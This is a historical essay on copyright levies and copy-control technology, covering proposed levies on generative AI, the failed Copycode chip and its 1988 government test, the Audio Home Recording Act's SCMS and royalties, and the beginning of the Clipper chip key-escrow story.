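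In April 2026 the Court of Justice limited the levy more sharply, ruling that the private copying exception does not cover songs and films that subscribers download inside a streaming app to play offline. Device makers therefore owe no levy for these copies, as Clarke-Williams (2026) reported in *No copyright levy on offline streaming copies, EU court says*. Dutch collecting societies had wanted device makers to pay, and HP and Dell objected. The two companies lost in the District Court of The Hague and won on appeal, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the private copying exception*, and the Dutch Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice for guidance. Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice ruled that offline streaming copies do not fall within* (2026) gives three reasons that the exception does not apply: the service makes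 the copy, the subscriber cannot open it outside the app, and the copyright holder can still block access.

Here a technical control has replaced the levy. Encryption in the app lets rights holders refuse copying, which they could not do with cassettes, and they can charge the streaming service for a licence. GEMA's *Annual Report 2025* records €318.9 million from streaming and €50.6 million from the levy on devices and media. The levy income fell from €56.8 million the year before, and VG Bild-Kunst's *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, from the German visual artists' society, also reports a broad fall in private copying income. ZPÜ's income rose that year, but it paid its members less than in 2024, which may account for some of the fall.

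### A levy on generative AI

Since 2023, scholars, creators' groups and some technology firms have proposed a similar charge on companies that sell generative AI, systems that produce text, images or music after training on large collections of existing work. As with home taping, the number of works makes it difficult to get permission for each one. Unlike a tape levy, which charges the maker of a machine for what its customers copy, an AI levy would charge a company for its own copying to train its system.

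The proposals differ on what the payment is for. heise online's *Legal scholars* describes a plan by the legal scholar Josef Drexl, who argues that AI displaces human work from the market even when it copies nothing. His flat-rate levy would therefore pay creators whether or not a company had trained on their work, so nobody would have to prove which works a system had used or negotiate at length. But payment would be only weakly linked to use, which was the objection to taxing blank tape. Basing the rate on displaced work would also require the kind of estimate that varied so widely in 1988.

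*Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright*, from Open Future, a European think tank that supports open access to knowledge, warns that payments tied to acts of copying would mostly benefit the largest rights holders. It proposes a similar remedy, a levy on revenue from services whose models were trained on publicly available information, with the money also supporting smaller publications and public-interest projects. In Britain, *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) proposes compulsory payment as a condition of market access, along with transparency that auditors can check. It presents the levy as part of a system of enforceable permission, not a relaxation of copyright.

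In March 2026 the head of the French AI developer Mistral AI also called for a levy on sales of AI models in Europe, to pay for a fund supporting culture. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*, which relies on a report by the news agency AFP, puts the rate at 1.0 to 1.5 per cent of revenue, though published accounts of the rate differ. In exchange, AI companies would gain legal certainty about copyright. The levy bills of 1982 offered American recorder makers a similar trade. Mistral's proposal has less appeal for an AI company that has already bought licences.

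EU institutions have so far asked for payment without settling on a levy. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). Axel Voss, the member who drafted it, wanted clear rules on which works AI developers may use and payment for the works' owners, according to Woollacott, in *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026) found that the text made some progress on payment but less than the situation required. Collecting societies instead emphasise collective licensing, in which they negotiate with AI firms on behalf of many creators. Sacem Luxembourg's *Generative AI & Copyright* (2026) presents this as the efficient solution in its summary of the vote. A licence preserves the owner's power to refuse, which a levy normally takes away.

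In June 2026 the European Commission was still collecting evidence for a possible change to copyright law. GESAC, which represents Europe's authors' societies, told it that new legislation was the only effective answer to generative AI. GESAC (2026) also cited a summary in which the Danish presidency of the EU Council reported that a strong majority of member states wanted further measures.

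## Copycode: a proposed copy-blocking chip fails a government test, 1986 to 1988

After failing to win a royalty on home taping, American record companies asked for a chip that would stop digital audio tape (DAT) recorders from copying. Japanese manufacturers were then preparing to sell the machines in the United States. In September 1986 Stanley Gortikov, president of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), published an open letter to Japan in Billboard magazine. The Bulwark's *When American Record Companies Hated Japan* quotes his claim that Japan's equipment makers were planning an "assassination". The Congressional Record of 19 September prints the letter on the same page as the Digital Audio Tape Tariff Act, an early bill on copy-code scanners.

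### How Copycode worked

DAT recorders already had two barriers against digital copying of compact discs. According to Mitchell's *Is DAT Doomed?*, the recorders refused any digital signal that carried a copy-protection flag, and consumer models could not record at the sampling rate that discs used. But an owner could still connect the player by analog cable, and the recorder would convert the sound back to digital form. That tape could then be copied digitally without limit. Flags in the digital signal do not pass through an analog cable, so the record companies wanted a mark in the sound itself.

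Copycode, developed by CBS Records, marked a recording by removing a narrow band of frequencies from it. The studio encoder centred this band on 3,840 Hz, between the highest B-flat and the highest B on a piano. Bell, Stenbakken and colleagues (1988) found in *Evaluation of A Copy Prevention Method for Digital Audio Tape Systems* that less than 0.01 per cent of the original amplitude remained at the centre of the band, but 71 per cent remained 110 Hz to either side. Few instruments play notes that high, but many produce overtones there, and overtones give an instrument its characteristic sound. The ear is also most sensitive near this frequency. The encoder therefore compared the music in the band with the music half an octave below, and stopped removing the band when listeners were likely to notice.

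A chip in the recorder measured the strength of the music in the band and just above and below it. If the music stayed weak in the band for about 13 to 15 seconds, but not on either side, the recorder stopped. The delay helped the chip tell deliberate gaps from natural ones in the music. The chip also shifted its filters up and down in a cycle of about 35 seconds to catch deliberate gaps that had moved slightly in frequency. As a result, the same track could stop the recorder on one playing and not on the next.

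Feldman (1987), in *Unbalancing Act*, argued that the designers faced an unavoidable trade-off, because a narrower gap would be harder to hear but would take the chip longer to recognise. Feldman was a technical witness for the Home Recording Rights Coalition, the makers' side in the earlier fight over levies. He also warned that a violin or clarinet note might have overtones on either side of the band and none inside it. The chip would then block an unmarked recording, even one the user had made.

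### The campaign for a compulsory chip

The record industry's international federation, IFPI, took Copycode first to the European Commission. According to *Deciding on DAT* (Fox, 1988), it began asking the Commission in May 1986 to make the chip compulsory in DAT recorders, a few weeks after the British government had promised the industry a levy on tape. The two requests were hard to reconcile, since a levy in effect accepts home taping and the chip would prevent much of it. Inside the Commission, the copyright department wanted Copycode as soon as possible, while telecommunications staff who knew about audio were worried.

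IFPI and CBS first demonstrated the system to a wider audience in May 1987, when 200 record executives applauded it at a London hotel. The next day, a small audience, mostly audio engineers, heard it at EMI's Abbey Road studios and criticised it severely. George Martin, the Beatles' producer, had urged the hotel audience to support Copycode, but he acknowledged that he had tested it only on music that CBS had encoded for him. EMI had also tried adding an identification code to the gap. The industry dropped that idea after Gallup gave a trial disc to 50 owners of compact disc players, who could hear the difference. Meanwhile the Dutch electronics firm Philips proposed an alternative that would allow one digital copy of a disc but no digital copies of that copy. The Commission was still undecided in December 1987, and Fox expected it to wait for a test under way in the United States.

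The American campaign had moved faster. In 1987 the Reagan administration proposed a compulsory chip, and members of Congress introduced H.R. 1384 in the House and S. 506 in the Senate. The RIAA (1988) described the terms in a letter to the Justice Department. Record companies could choose whether to mark their music, and CBS offered the technology royalty-free. Courts could fine consumers and retailers at least $50,000, and jail them for up to two years, for knowingly importing a machine without the chip.

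The House bill would have required the chip for only one year. Waxman (1990), in *Digital Audio Tape Recorder Act of 1990*, said he sponsored it to give Congress time to balance home taping against the rights of copyright holders. On 25 March 1987 the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 24 to 18 to add the one-year rule to a trade bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Music Industry Wins a Round in Digital Fight* (1987), Waxman said that nobody could "roll them back" once unrestricted machines were on sale. Representative Al Swift replied that cassette decks already copied music faster and more cheaply. The rule was removed from the trade bill for procedural reasons before the full House considered it, but the separate House bill, H.R. 1384, remained pending.

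### Conflicting demonstrations

Both industries demonstrated Copycode to the House and Senate copyright subcommittees. DeConcini (1990), in *Digital Audio Tape Recorder Act*, recalled that Copycode did no discernible harm to the music in the record companies' demonstration but obviously did in the electronics companies'. The members could not tell which demonstration was accurate. Feldman, who demonstrated the gap for the coalition, had used specifications that CBS's engineers had given him nearly two years earlier. Supporters of Copycode said these were out of date, but CBS would not give him the new ones.

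Informal listening did not settle the matter either. In a note to Feldman's article, the editor of Audio magazine described taking a double-blind test at CBS with three companions, in which neither the listeners nor the person running the session knew which version was playing. One of the four was right on nine of 11 trials, and the editor concluded that the system was audible. A person who guesses will get nine or more right about 3 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of four people guessing will do so is about one in eight.

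On 21 May 1987 the chairmen of the two subcommittees, Senator Dennis DeConcini and Representative Robert Kastenmeier, asked the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, for an impartial test. Their letter set three questions:

- Does the system stop DAT machines from recording?
- Does it reduce the quality of the marked music?
- Can users bypass it, and how easily?

The RIAA and the Home Recording Rights Coalition agreed to pay for the study, and both suggested music for it. CBS supplied two encoders and the recorders containing its chip. A House commerce subcommittee approved H.R. 1384 on 3 August without waiting for the results, but added an amendment that let the Secretary of Commerce withdraw Copycode if the bureau found that it audibly degraded music or was easy to bypass.

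### Did it stop the right recordings?

The bureau's engineers judged Copycode a success if it blocked all or part of a marked track and left unmarked tracks alone. They played 502 unmarked tracks from 54 compact discs into the recorder, most of them two or three times, and the chip wrongly blocked ten. They then replayed tracks on which the chip had come close to stopping the recorder, some of them dozens of times, and the total rose to 16 tracks on ten discs, or about 3 per cent. Organ and violin recordings were especially likely to be blocked, as Feldman had predicted for the violin. The true number was probably higher, since the engineers did not replay every track so often, but most of the affected tracks were blocked on only some playings.

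The results for marked music were much worse. With one encoder, the recorder failed to block 139 of 150 tracks on at least one playing. With the other, it failed on 112 of 280. The total was 251 of 430, which the bureau summarised as about half. Because each track was played a few times, the chance of copying it on any single attempt was lower, but home tapers could try again.

The two encoders performed differently because the first switched off its filter more often, leaving long stretches of music without a mark. The second marked more of the music and so blocked more copies, but the bureau noted that this could make the missing sound easier to notice. CBS could have adjusted the first encoder to work more like the second, though this might have made the music sound worse.

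### Could listeners hear it?

Irwin Pollack, a University of Michigan professor, helped design two series of double-blind listening tests. In the first, 87 people heard short passages from 20 compact disc recordings and four synthesizer pieces. Most worked in music production, recording or broadcasting. They heard each passage in pairs and had to say whether the two versions were the same or different. The two versions were identical in half the pairs, so anyone who guessed, or always gave one answer, would average 50 per cent correct.

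Listeners scored above chance by a statistically significant margin on eight of the 24 passages. They were right 90.5 per cent of the time on a synthesizer chord that the bureau had designed to reveal the gap, and 70.1 per cent of the time on a passage from Prokofiev's *Alexander Nevsky*. On most of the other passages they did little better than chance. Even without the synthesizer pieces, 58 of the 84 listeners in the main analysis scored above 50 per cent and 22 scored below. Bell and colleagues calculated that guessing would produce such a split about 3.5 times in 100,000.

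In the second series, 15 recording engineers, equipment designers and musicians had more time. Each worked alone with ten selections of about a minute, switching at will between an unmarked reference and two other versions, one of them marked. On two selections, one by Prokofiev and one by the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny, 12 of the 15 picked out the marked version.

If all 15 listeners were guessing, the chance of at least 12 being right on a given selection would be about 1.8 per cent, or 576 of the 32,768 equally likely sets of answers. Across ten selections, guessing would produce at least one such result more than a tenth of the time, but two or more only about 1 per cent of the time. One listener also got all ten selections right, and two others got nine.

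These results contradict the claim that nobody could hear Copycode, but they do not show how often an ordinary buyer would notice it. The bureau chose passages and listeners likely to reveal an effect. It also counted any audible difference as a loss of quality, without asking which version people preferred. Its work also exposed a weakness in the opponents' evidence. The coalition had supplied a list of moments in recordings where its consultant had heard damage, but CBS's encoders did not remove the band at most of them. This may partly explain why the two demonstrations before Congress had sounded so different.

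### Could users bypass it?

The bureau's engineers built five bypass circuits, and all five worked. None required changes to the recorder. The parts for each cost about $100, while DAT recorders sold for about $1,300 in Japan. Designing such a circuit took an engineer's training, but a technician who could read a circuit diagram could build one and sell it to people with no technical skill.

### After the test

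The bureau concluded that the system "does not achieve its stated purpose", and the RIAA quickly abandoned it. Trish Heimers, an RIAA spokeswoman, told Graves, in *DAT*, that the association withdrew its support as soon as it found that the system was audible. The bills died when that Congress ended in 1988, though they might have died even without the test. In January, weeks before the results, Kastenmeier had said that he did not expect Congress to keep DAT machines out or require a coding device, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Digital audio tape machines will soon be sold in US*.

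The test settled whether this version of Copycode worked. Both industries had paid for it, CBS had chosen the equipment, and the questions were fixed beforehand, so the RIAA had little basis for calling it unfair. In a letter of December 1988, the RIAA accepted that Copycode had failed. The argument about whether home taping did harm continued even after a later official survey.

The study covered only the devices CBS had sent. The bureau did not try to improve them, examine how much they varied in production, or test any other way of marking music. The RIAA therefore planned to pay the research firm Bolt, Beranek & Newman for a replacement that would overcome the faults the bureau had found. It expected to spend $80,000 on a review of existing systems and $900,000 on development. The new system might allow limited copying or help collect fees for copies, neither of which Copycode could do.

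Jason Berman, Gortikov's successor as RIAA president, also vowed in March 1988 to sue any manufacturer that sold a consumer DAT recorder in the United States. The legal case looked weak. Ralph Oman, the head of the Copyright Office, had said in January that the machines had many legitimate uses and that courts would not hold them unlawful, following the reasoning of the Betamax ruling. The Office of Technology Assessment later warned that rights holders who threatened manufacturers to keep unrestricted recorders off the market would run a high risk of antitrust suits.

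Heimers told Graves that the threat to sue was really meant to tell manufacturers, "Let's sit down together and talk." Kastenmeier and DeConcini were also urging both industries to talk, and the talks led in 1989 to an agreement on a different copy control for DAT recorders. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that in January 1990 Berman still said the RIAA might sue Sony and Matsushita if they sold recorders before Congress had written the agreement into law.

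## The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992: the bargain that became law

After Copycode failed, record companies and the makers of digital audio tape (DAT) recorders agreed on a different copy control. Their agreement took three more years to become law, largely because it included no payments to songwriters.

### The Athens agreement

The two industries reached a compromise in 1989, known as the Athens Agreement. Manufacturers promised to build the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS) into their DAT recorders. SCMS allows any number of digital copies of an original disc or tape but blocks copies of those copies. In return, the record companies agreed to stop opposing the import and sale of the machines, according to Kraut's *The Audio Home Recording Act* (1992).

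The record companies had given up Copycode, which would have blocked all copying of marked music, for an arrangement resembling the one Philips had proposed in 1987. The makers had also made concessions, although the Betamax ruling already protected sellers of devices with substantial lawful uses. Elkman and Christie (2004), in *A Negotiated Solution to Audio Home Recording?*, explain that the makers needed the record companies' cooperation, because a new tape format would sell poorly unless the companies released music on it, and no maker wanted to launch a recorder under threat of a lawsuit. Digital copying also gave the companies' lawyers a reason to argue that the Betamax ruling did not apply. Elkman and Christie suggest that the companies' bargaining position may have been stronger than their legal case.

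The control placed little burden on the makers, because few people made copies of copies. The government survey of 1988 had found this, and Gary Shapiro of the Electronic Industries Association later told Congress that such copying was an infrequent exception. The record companies therefore gained protection more against what customers might do in the future than against what they were already doing.

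### The songwriters' suit

Senator Dennis DeConcini introduced a bill based on the agreement in April 1990. Songwriters and music publishers strongly opposed it because it paid them nothing for the sales they lost to home taping, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the later act, *Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1992). SCMS allowed any number of first copies, including tapes of discs borrowed from friends.

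A coalition of songwriters and publishers commissioned a survey from the Roper Organization, in which 34 per cent of tapers said they would not have bought the music they taped. Roper counted the rest as lost buyers and estimated that the industry lost 322.5 million sales a year to taping. That is probably much too high, since the 1988 government survey had suggested that at most about one taping in five displaced a sale. Even the lower estimate implies some loss to songwriters.

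The Senate held hearings in June 1990, shortly after the announcement of another digital format, the digital compact cassette. The bill's supporters could not agree on whether it covered recorders for the new format. Senators urged all the parties to find a compromise, and the bill did not advance.

Sony had begun selling DAT recorders with SCMS in the United States that June. On 9 July the lyricist Sammy Cahn and a group of songwriters and publishers sued the company on behalf of 40,000 copyright owners. In *Cahn v. Sony* they asked a federal court in New York to ban imports of Sony's recorders and blank cassettes. They argued that people would use the machines overwhelmingly for infringing copying, which would have put the recorders outside the protection of the Betamax ruling.

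Bambauer (2024), in *Everything You Want*, considers this claim weak and notes that Sony's decision to settle has puzzled commentators, since the company had won nearly the same argument in 1984. But Sony had since bought CBS Records, the developer of Copycode, and so earned money from music as well as recorders. Hull (2002) reports in *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* that by 1990 three of the six largest record companies had ties to hardware makers: CBS to Sony, PolyGram to Philips and MCA to Matsushita. For these firms, part of any royalty on recorders would go back to a related company.

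In June 1991 the parties reached a compromise that added royalties to the copy control. They announced it on 11 July and settled the suit. The songwriters and publishers dropped their claims, and Sony agreed to support a law that would impose the royalties. According to Elkman and Christie, twelve lawyers for the parties drafted the bill. DeConcini introduced it in the Senate on 1 August, and Representative Jack Brooks introduced the same text in the House the next day.

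### What the dispute cost the makers

The best account of the makers' reasons is John Roach's testimony of 29 October 1991, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1992). Roach headed the Tandy Corporation, which made electronics, owned the Radio Shack stores, and had annual sales of more than $4.5 billion. He said that audio sales had been flat and that the shops had received no exciting new audio product since the compact disc in the early 1980s. Tandy was developing a digital compact cassette recorder but hesitated to release it. Cahn had sued Sony within weeks of the DAT launch, and more than a year later record companies were still releasing little music on DAT. Roach complained that a marketing budget for a new audio product now had to include money for lawyers.

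He did not concede that home taping was unlawful. He said Tandy often paid royalties without being convinced that it infringed anything, and in this case it was willing "to pay their bill to pass your bill". The royalty rates in the bill were low, and in return Tandy would get an end to the litigation.

Roach wanted the bill to pass, so he had reason to stress the harm caused by delay. Flat sales may have had other causes, such as the recession or the high price of the machines. Still, four years passed between the announcement of DAT recorders for the American market and the first authorised sales.

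The hearing included few critics. Philip Greenspun, a research assistant at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the journalist Frank Beacham testified against the bill. Linda Golodner of the National Consumers League supported it because consumers would get new products and a clear right to tape at home. She said consumers could accept the royalties only because they were modest and capped. Bambauer argues that consumers had no real part in the negotiations, although the committee report lists consumer groups among those represented.

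Congress changed some details. It limited increases in the royalty ceiling to the rate of inflation, and reduced the damages for selling a recorder that did not comply. It left the main terms alone. The Senate passed the bill on 17 June 1992, the House passed an amended version on 22 September, and the act took effect on 28 October. The bargain had these main terms:

| Party | Gave | Got |
|---|---|---|
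| Device makers | A copy control in digital recorders, and royalties on recorders and blank media | Protection from copyright suits over digital and analog recorders |
| Record companies | Their claims against home taping, and any payment for analog taping | A limit on copies of digital copies, and the largest share of the royalties |
| Songwriters and publishers | The suit against Sony | One-third of the royalties |
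| Consumers | Higher prices if makers passed on the royalties, and the ability to make digital copies of copies | Protection from suits over noncommercial taping |
| Computer firms | Their objections to the bill | The exclusion of computers |

### How the copy control works

When one digital machine sends music to another, it also sends a few bits that describe the recording. These bits travel beside the sound, so SCMS does not change the music as Copycode did. The specification that the Senate committee printed with its bill tells a DAT recorder to check three items:

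- The copyright bit, or C bit, is 0 if the owner asserts copyright and 1 if not.
- The category code, seven bits long, identifies the kind of device sending the music, such as a compact disc player or a tape machine.
- The generation bit, or L bit, shows whether the music comes from an original or a copy. Its meaning depends on the category: for a disc player 0 means an original, but for a tape machine 1 does.

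The recorder also writes a two-bit code on the new tape. The code "00" allows unlimited copying, "10" allows no further digital copies, and "11" allows one more generation of digital copies.

When someone copies a copyrighted compact disc onto digital audio tape (DAT), the player sends a C bit of 0, the code for a disc player and an L bit that marks an original. The recorder makes the copy and writes "10" on the tape. If the owner then plays this tape into another DAT recorder, the "10" makes the tape machine send a C bit of 0 and an L bit that marks a copy, so the second recorder will not record it. The owner can still make any number of first copies from the disc.

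Music that arrives through an analog cable carries none of this information, so the recorder writes "11" on the first tape, which permits one further generation. People who record their own band through a microphone face the same limit, even though they own the music, because the system cannot distinguish them from someone copying an album through an analog connection.

A person who cannot make a digital copy of a copy can also get around the control by connecting the machines with an analog cable and making a slightly imperfect copy. Greenspun told the Senate that he and another engineer, George Wilson, had shown the year before that a handful of common electronic parts could defeat SCMS. The act bans the sale of devices whose primary purpose or effect is to bypass the control, but not ordinary analog cables.

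Congress asked for a much lighter review of SCMS than of Copycode. The government's measurement laboratory, by then called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reviewed the specification and reported in March 1992 that the system would regulate serial copying as intended and did not conflict with any standards or equipment the laboratory knew of. It did not discuss in its letter how easily users could bypass the system. That question was as relevant as it had been for Copycode, though audible damage was less of a concern.

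The *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (U.S. Congress, 1992) lets device makers use SCMS, a system that does the same job and works with SCMS devices, or another system that the Secretary of Commerce certifies. It also forbids anyone to encode false information about a recording's copyright status or generation. In practice, this ban works as an encoding rule, since a record company may not label an original disc as a copy to prevent home taping altogether.

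### The royalty on an $800 recorder

Under the act, whoever first makes or imports a digital audio recorder and sells it in the United States owes 2 per cent of its transfer price, which is roughly the wholesale price. The minimum payment is $1, which applies to recorders below $50 wholesale. The maximum for a single recorder is $8, which applies above $400, so the payment on an $800 recorder is only 1 per cent of its price. The maximum for a unit that contains more than one recorder is $12.

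Before paying rights holders, the Copyright Office and the Copyright Royalty Tribunal deduct their costs. Ignoring those costs, the $8 divides as follows:

| Recipient | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Record companies | 38.40% | $3.07 |
| Featured artists | 25.60% | $2.05 |
| Songwriters | 16.67% | $1.33 |
| Music publishers | 16.67% | $1.33 |
| Fund for other musicians, set up with the American Federation of Musicians | 1.75% | $0.14 |
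| Fund for other vocalists, set up with the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists | 0.92% | $0.07 |

The two union funds pay session musicians and backing singers whether or not they belong to the unions. The members of each group share its amount. Hull reports that about a quarter of the money went to costs in the early years. At that rate, all songwriters together would receive about $1 from the $800 recorder.

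Blank digital media carry a royalty of 3 per cent of the transfer price, with no cap and no minimum, so a tape that a maker sells to shops for $5 brings in 15 cents. These amounts bear little relation to the nearly $1 billion a year that record companies said they lost to home taping. At $8 a machine, royalties on recorders alone would match that loss only if makers sold about 125 million recorders a year.

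Ralph Oman of the Copyright Office told the Senate that the royalties would also help Americans collect millions of dollars from countries whose levy schemes required reciprocity.

### The liability shield

Section 1008 of the act bars copyright suits over making, importing or selling digital and analog audio recorders and blank media. It also bars suits against consumers for using them noncommercially to record music. These protections cover analog recorders even though their makers pay no royalty and install no copy controls.

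Hull points out that the section provides only that "no action may be brought"; it does not declare home taping lawful. Its limits are somewhat unclear. The Senate report gave the example of a person taping music for use at home or in the car, or for a family member. The statute's wording might also cover tapes for friends, provided nobody uses them commercially.

Rights holders can still sue firms that break the act's own rules. A court may award up to $2,500 for each recorder without the required control and up to $25 for each recording with false coding. The act's shield against infringement suits also does not cover sellers' other conduct. In 2007 a federal court held that the shield covered XM Satellite Radio's distribution of recorders, but that XM could still face claims over other alleged infringement.

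### Why computers are outside the act

The computer industry was not part of the original dispute, but it could obstruct the bill. In November 1991 its trade association warned that the bill defined a recording so broadly that it might cover computer programs that made sounds. The Senate committee invented the word "audiogram" to separate music recordings from other material. The committee expected the new term to spare Congress from revisiting the subject almost every year as technology changed.

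The final act replaced "audiogram" with "digital musical recording" and excluded computers in several ways. A device counts as a digital audio recorder only if its maker designed or marketed its recording function mainly for making private copies of music, and personal computers fail that test. A digital musical recording must contain only sounds and incidental material, and an object that also contains computer programs does not qualify. Blank media are exempt from the royalty if sellers market them mainly for copying films or computer data and most consumers use them that way.

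The act also exempts professional recorders, dictation machines and answering machines. An early draft covered recorders "now known or later developed", and Kraut praised that wording because Congress would not have to amend the act for each new invention. The final definition of a recorder omits those words, but the exclusion of computers proved far more important.

Computer firms had good reason to insist on the exclusion. A copy control in every computer would have affected many uses unrelated to music, and computer buyers would have paid royalties to record companies. Elkman and Christie conclude that the computer industry's consent depended on the exclusion. Without it, the music and electronics industries would have faced a powerful opponent to their deal.

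### Weak sales and small royalties

The recorders covered by the act never became popular. Sony abandoned DAT as a consumer music format in favour of its MiniDisc, and DAT was used instead for computer data storage. By 1995, Hull notes, the trade magazine Billboard reported that industry executives considered the digital compact cassette dead and that the MiniDisc was selling badly. Americans kept buying compact discs and recording on ordinary cassettes.

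The royalties were correspondingly small. According to Bambauer, the government had expected $188 million in the first two years. In 2012 the fund paid out $5.5 million to 200,000 claimants, an average of $27.50 each.

Bambauer argues that the songwriters' suit delayed the recorders long enough for computers to overtake them. The delay probably hurt the recorders, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because makers had legal protection from 1992 and computers did not become a common way to copy music until several years later. Price, competing formats and a lack of recorded music on the new tapes are at least as plausible explanations.

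### Diamond and Denso

The most important case under the act concerned the Rio, a portable music player made by Diamond Multimedia. The Rio stored songs as compressed MP3 files, which it copied by cable from a computer's hard drive. In 1998 the record companies sued to stop its sale, arguing that it was a digital audio recorder and that Diamond therefore had to include SCMS and pay royalties.

A federal appeals court ruled for Diamond in 1999. Under the act, a device counts as a digital audio recorder only if it can copy a digital musical recording, either directly or from a transmission such as a broadcast. A hard drive usually contains computer programs as well as music, so it does not count as a digital musical recording. The Rio could copy only from a hard drive and could not record transmissions, so it was not a digital audio recorder. The trial judge had warned that excluding hard drives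 would "effectively eviscerate" the act, because a maker could escape it by passing music through a computer. The appeals court accepted that this might be true but thought Congress had created the loophole deliberately.

The ruling freed makers of MP3 players from the mandate, but the exclusion also denied some computer users the act's protection. In 2001, when the file-sharing service Napster tried to rely on section 1008, the same appeals court held that the act does not cover downloading MP3 files to a computer's hard drive. Section 1008 thus protected a person who taped a friend's album on a cassette recorder, but not one who copied the same album onto a computer.

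Rights holders tried again over systems in some cars that copied music from compact discs to a built-in hard drive. The Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, which collects royalties under the act, sued General Motors, the parts maker DENSO and others, arguing that the systems were digital audio recorders. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the alliance in *AARC v. Denso*. The Diamond case had involved copying from a hard drive and this one involved copying to a hard drive, a kind of storage that Congress had left out of its definition of a music recording.

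Germany's levy moved on to phones and computers, but the American royalty stayed with a class of machines that few people bought.

### The case against the act

Greenspun predicted much of this in 1991. He told the Senate that computers and home stereos would use identical recording media within five years and that the bill would then look "laughably shortsighted". He added that once even cheap computers could read and write digital audio, a ten-line program could defeat SCMS. He was broadly right about the technology but expected it too soon.

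Greenspun also feared that computer owners would pay royalties on every blank disk, with much of the money going to Japanese firms that owned both record companies and computer businesses. The final definitions largely prevented that. He also warned that Japanese suppliers would charge small American manufacturers $100 for SCMS chips that cost less than $2 to make. Roach replied that SCMS was in the public domain and that he expected chips to be readily available. But Tandy was a large buyer, so Roach's experience did not answer Greenspun's concern about small firms.

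Greenspun argued more convincingly that SCMS and the royalties would burden amateur musicians and blind people. The pop singer Debbie Gibson had testified that struggling artists did not need to make chains of copies, but amateur musicians often copy recordings back and forth while editing, which SCMS would prevent on a consumer machine. He estimated that a user who needed two recorders without SCMS would pay $5,000 for professional models otherwise identical to a $500 consumer one. Greenspun also said that blind people, who bought many recorders and blank tapes for letters and talking books, would pay royalties to record companies for recording their own voices. They would also struggle to use the analog bypass because they could not see the recording-level meters.

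Legal scholars have concentrated on how Congress made the law. In 1989 Jessica Litman argued that Congress had stopped asking whether a copyright bill was good and asked only whether the current stakeholders agreed on it. Elkman and Christie apply this argument to the 1992 act, and doubt that Congress formed its own view of the right balance between copyright owners and the public before adopting the parties' terms.

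They trace several of the act's inconsistencies to that process. Consumers pay for the right to make digital copies but not analog ones, apparently because the record companies gave up their claim to analog royalties during the negotiations. Royalties can be due on blank media because of how consumers commonly use them, whereas the test for recorders depends on how makers design or market them. A device that people use only for copying music can fall outside the act because the music passes through a computer. These distinctions are easier to explain by who took part in the negotiations or could block the bill than by any principle of copyright.

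Litman's argument concerns how the law was made, and a bargain between industries could still produce a sensible result. Bambauer makes a more practical criticism, that the act failed even the industry that helped write it. He compares it with laws that Congress tailored to makers of computer chips and boat hulls, which those industries also stopped using. He identifies two recurring causes. An industry that appears united contains groups with conflicting interests, so it weakens its own bill to keep their support. Its members also write their current products and business models into the law, so the law becomes outdated when the technology changes.

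The record companies fit this account well. They needed the computer industry's consent, and to get it they accepted an exclusion for the devices on which most digital copying would take place. But they may have had no better option. A bill that covered computers would have faced much stronger opposition and might have failed, leaving them with no royalties.

### The case for it

The act ended the dispute over audio recorders. Makers could sell new machines without fear of another suit like Cahn's, and songwriters received royalties that Congress had refused them throughout the 1980s. Kraut called the bill a "win-win-win" for consumers, the music industry and the electronics industry before anyone knew how the products would sell, but the legal protection did not depend on sales.

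Consumers also gained, because the Supreme Court had never decided whether home audio taping was lawful, and section 1008 removed the risk of a suit for anyone using a cassette recorder. Critics reply that if home taping was already fair use, consumers were paying for a right they already had. Elkman and Christie accept that the act gave consumers certainty in exchange. They also note that if a court had found taping to be fair use, rights holders would have received nothing, and if it had not, it could have awarded damages or banned the machines. Only legislation could let people tape at home, keep recorders on sale and pay rights holders.

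In 2002, Hull was still optimistic that the spread of digital recorders would increase the royalties. Compact discs had outsold cassettes by more than seven to one in 1999. He proposed that Congress create a way to adjust the royalty rates. The $5.5 million paid out ten years later suggests that higher rates would have made little difference without a wider definition of the devices subject to royalties.

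Elkman and Christie also asked whether Australia could copy the American bargain. Its High Court had said in 1993 that selling blank tape did not make the seller responsible for infringement by buyers. Australian makers of blank media would probably reject a similar deal, since they would pay royalties for protection from a risk they hardly faced. Makers of digital recorders had a less certain legal position, because a court might hold that they could have prevented copying by installing SCMS. Elkman and Christie thought this risk might persuade the recorder makers to negotiate.

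## The Clipper chip and the wiretap law: two government demands, 1993 to 1996

In the disputes over recorders, one industry wanted another to install a control. In 1993 and 1994, the United States government sought two controls for its own use. The Clipper chip would have encrypted telephone calls while the government kept copies of the keys, but almost no one bought it. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act required telephone carriers to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps, and Congress passed it in less than two months.

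The government made both demands because it worried that digital networks and cheap encryption would defeat wiretaps. In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden added language to a draft anti-terrorism bill saying that communications firms should ensure that the government could obtain the unencrypted contents of messages when the law allowed. The proposal did not advance, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of the encryption disputes that sides with Clipper's opponents. The government then pursued access to encrypted calls and access to networks separately.

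### How key escrow worked

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a key escrow system, outside parties hold a copy of the key and release it only under a set condition, which for Clipper was legal authority for a wiretap.

Each chip had a serial number and a permanent key. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the laboratory that had tested Copycode, kept half of the key and the Treasury Department kept the other half. During a call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh key for that conversation and exchanged a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the conversation's key encrypted with the chip's permanent key (Blaze 2011, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*).

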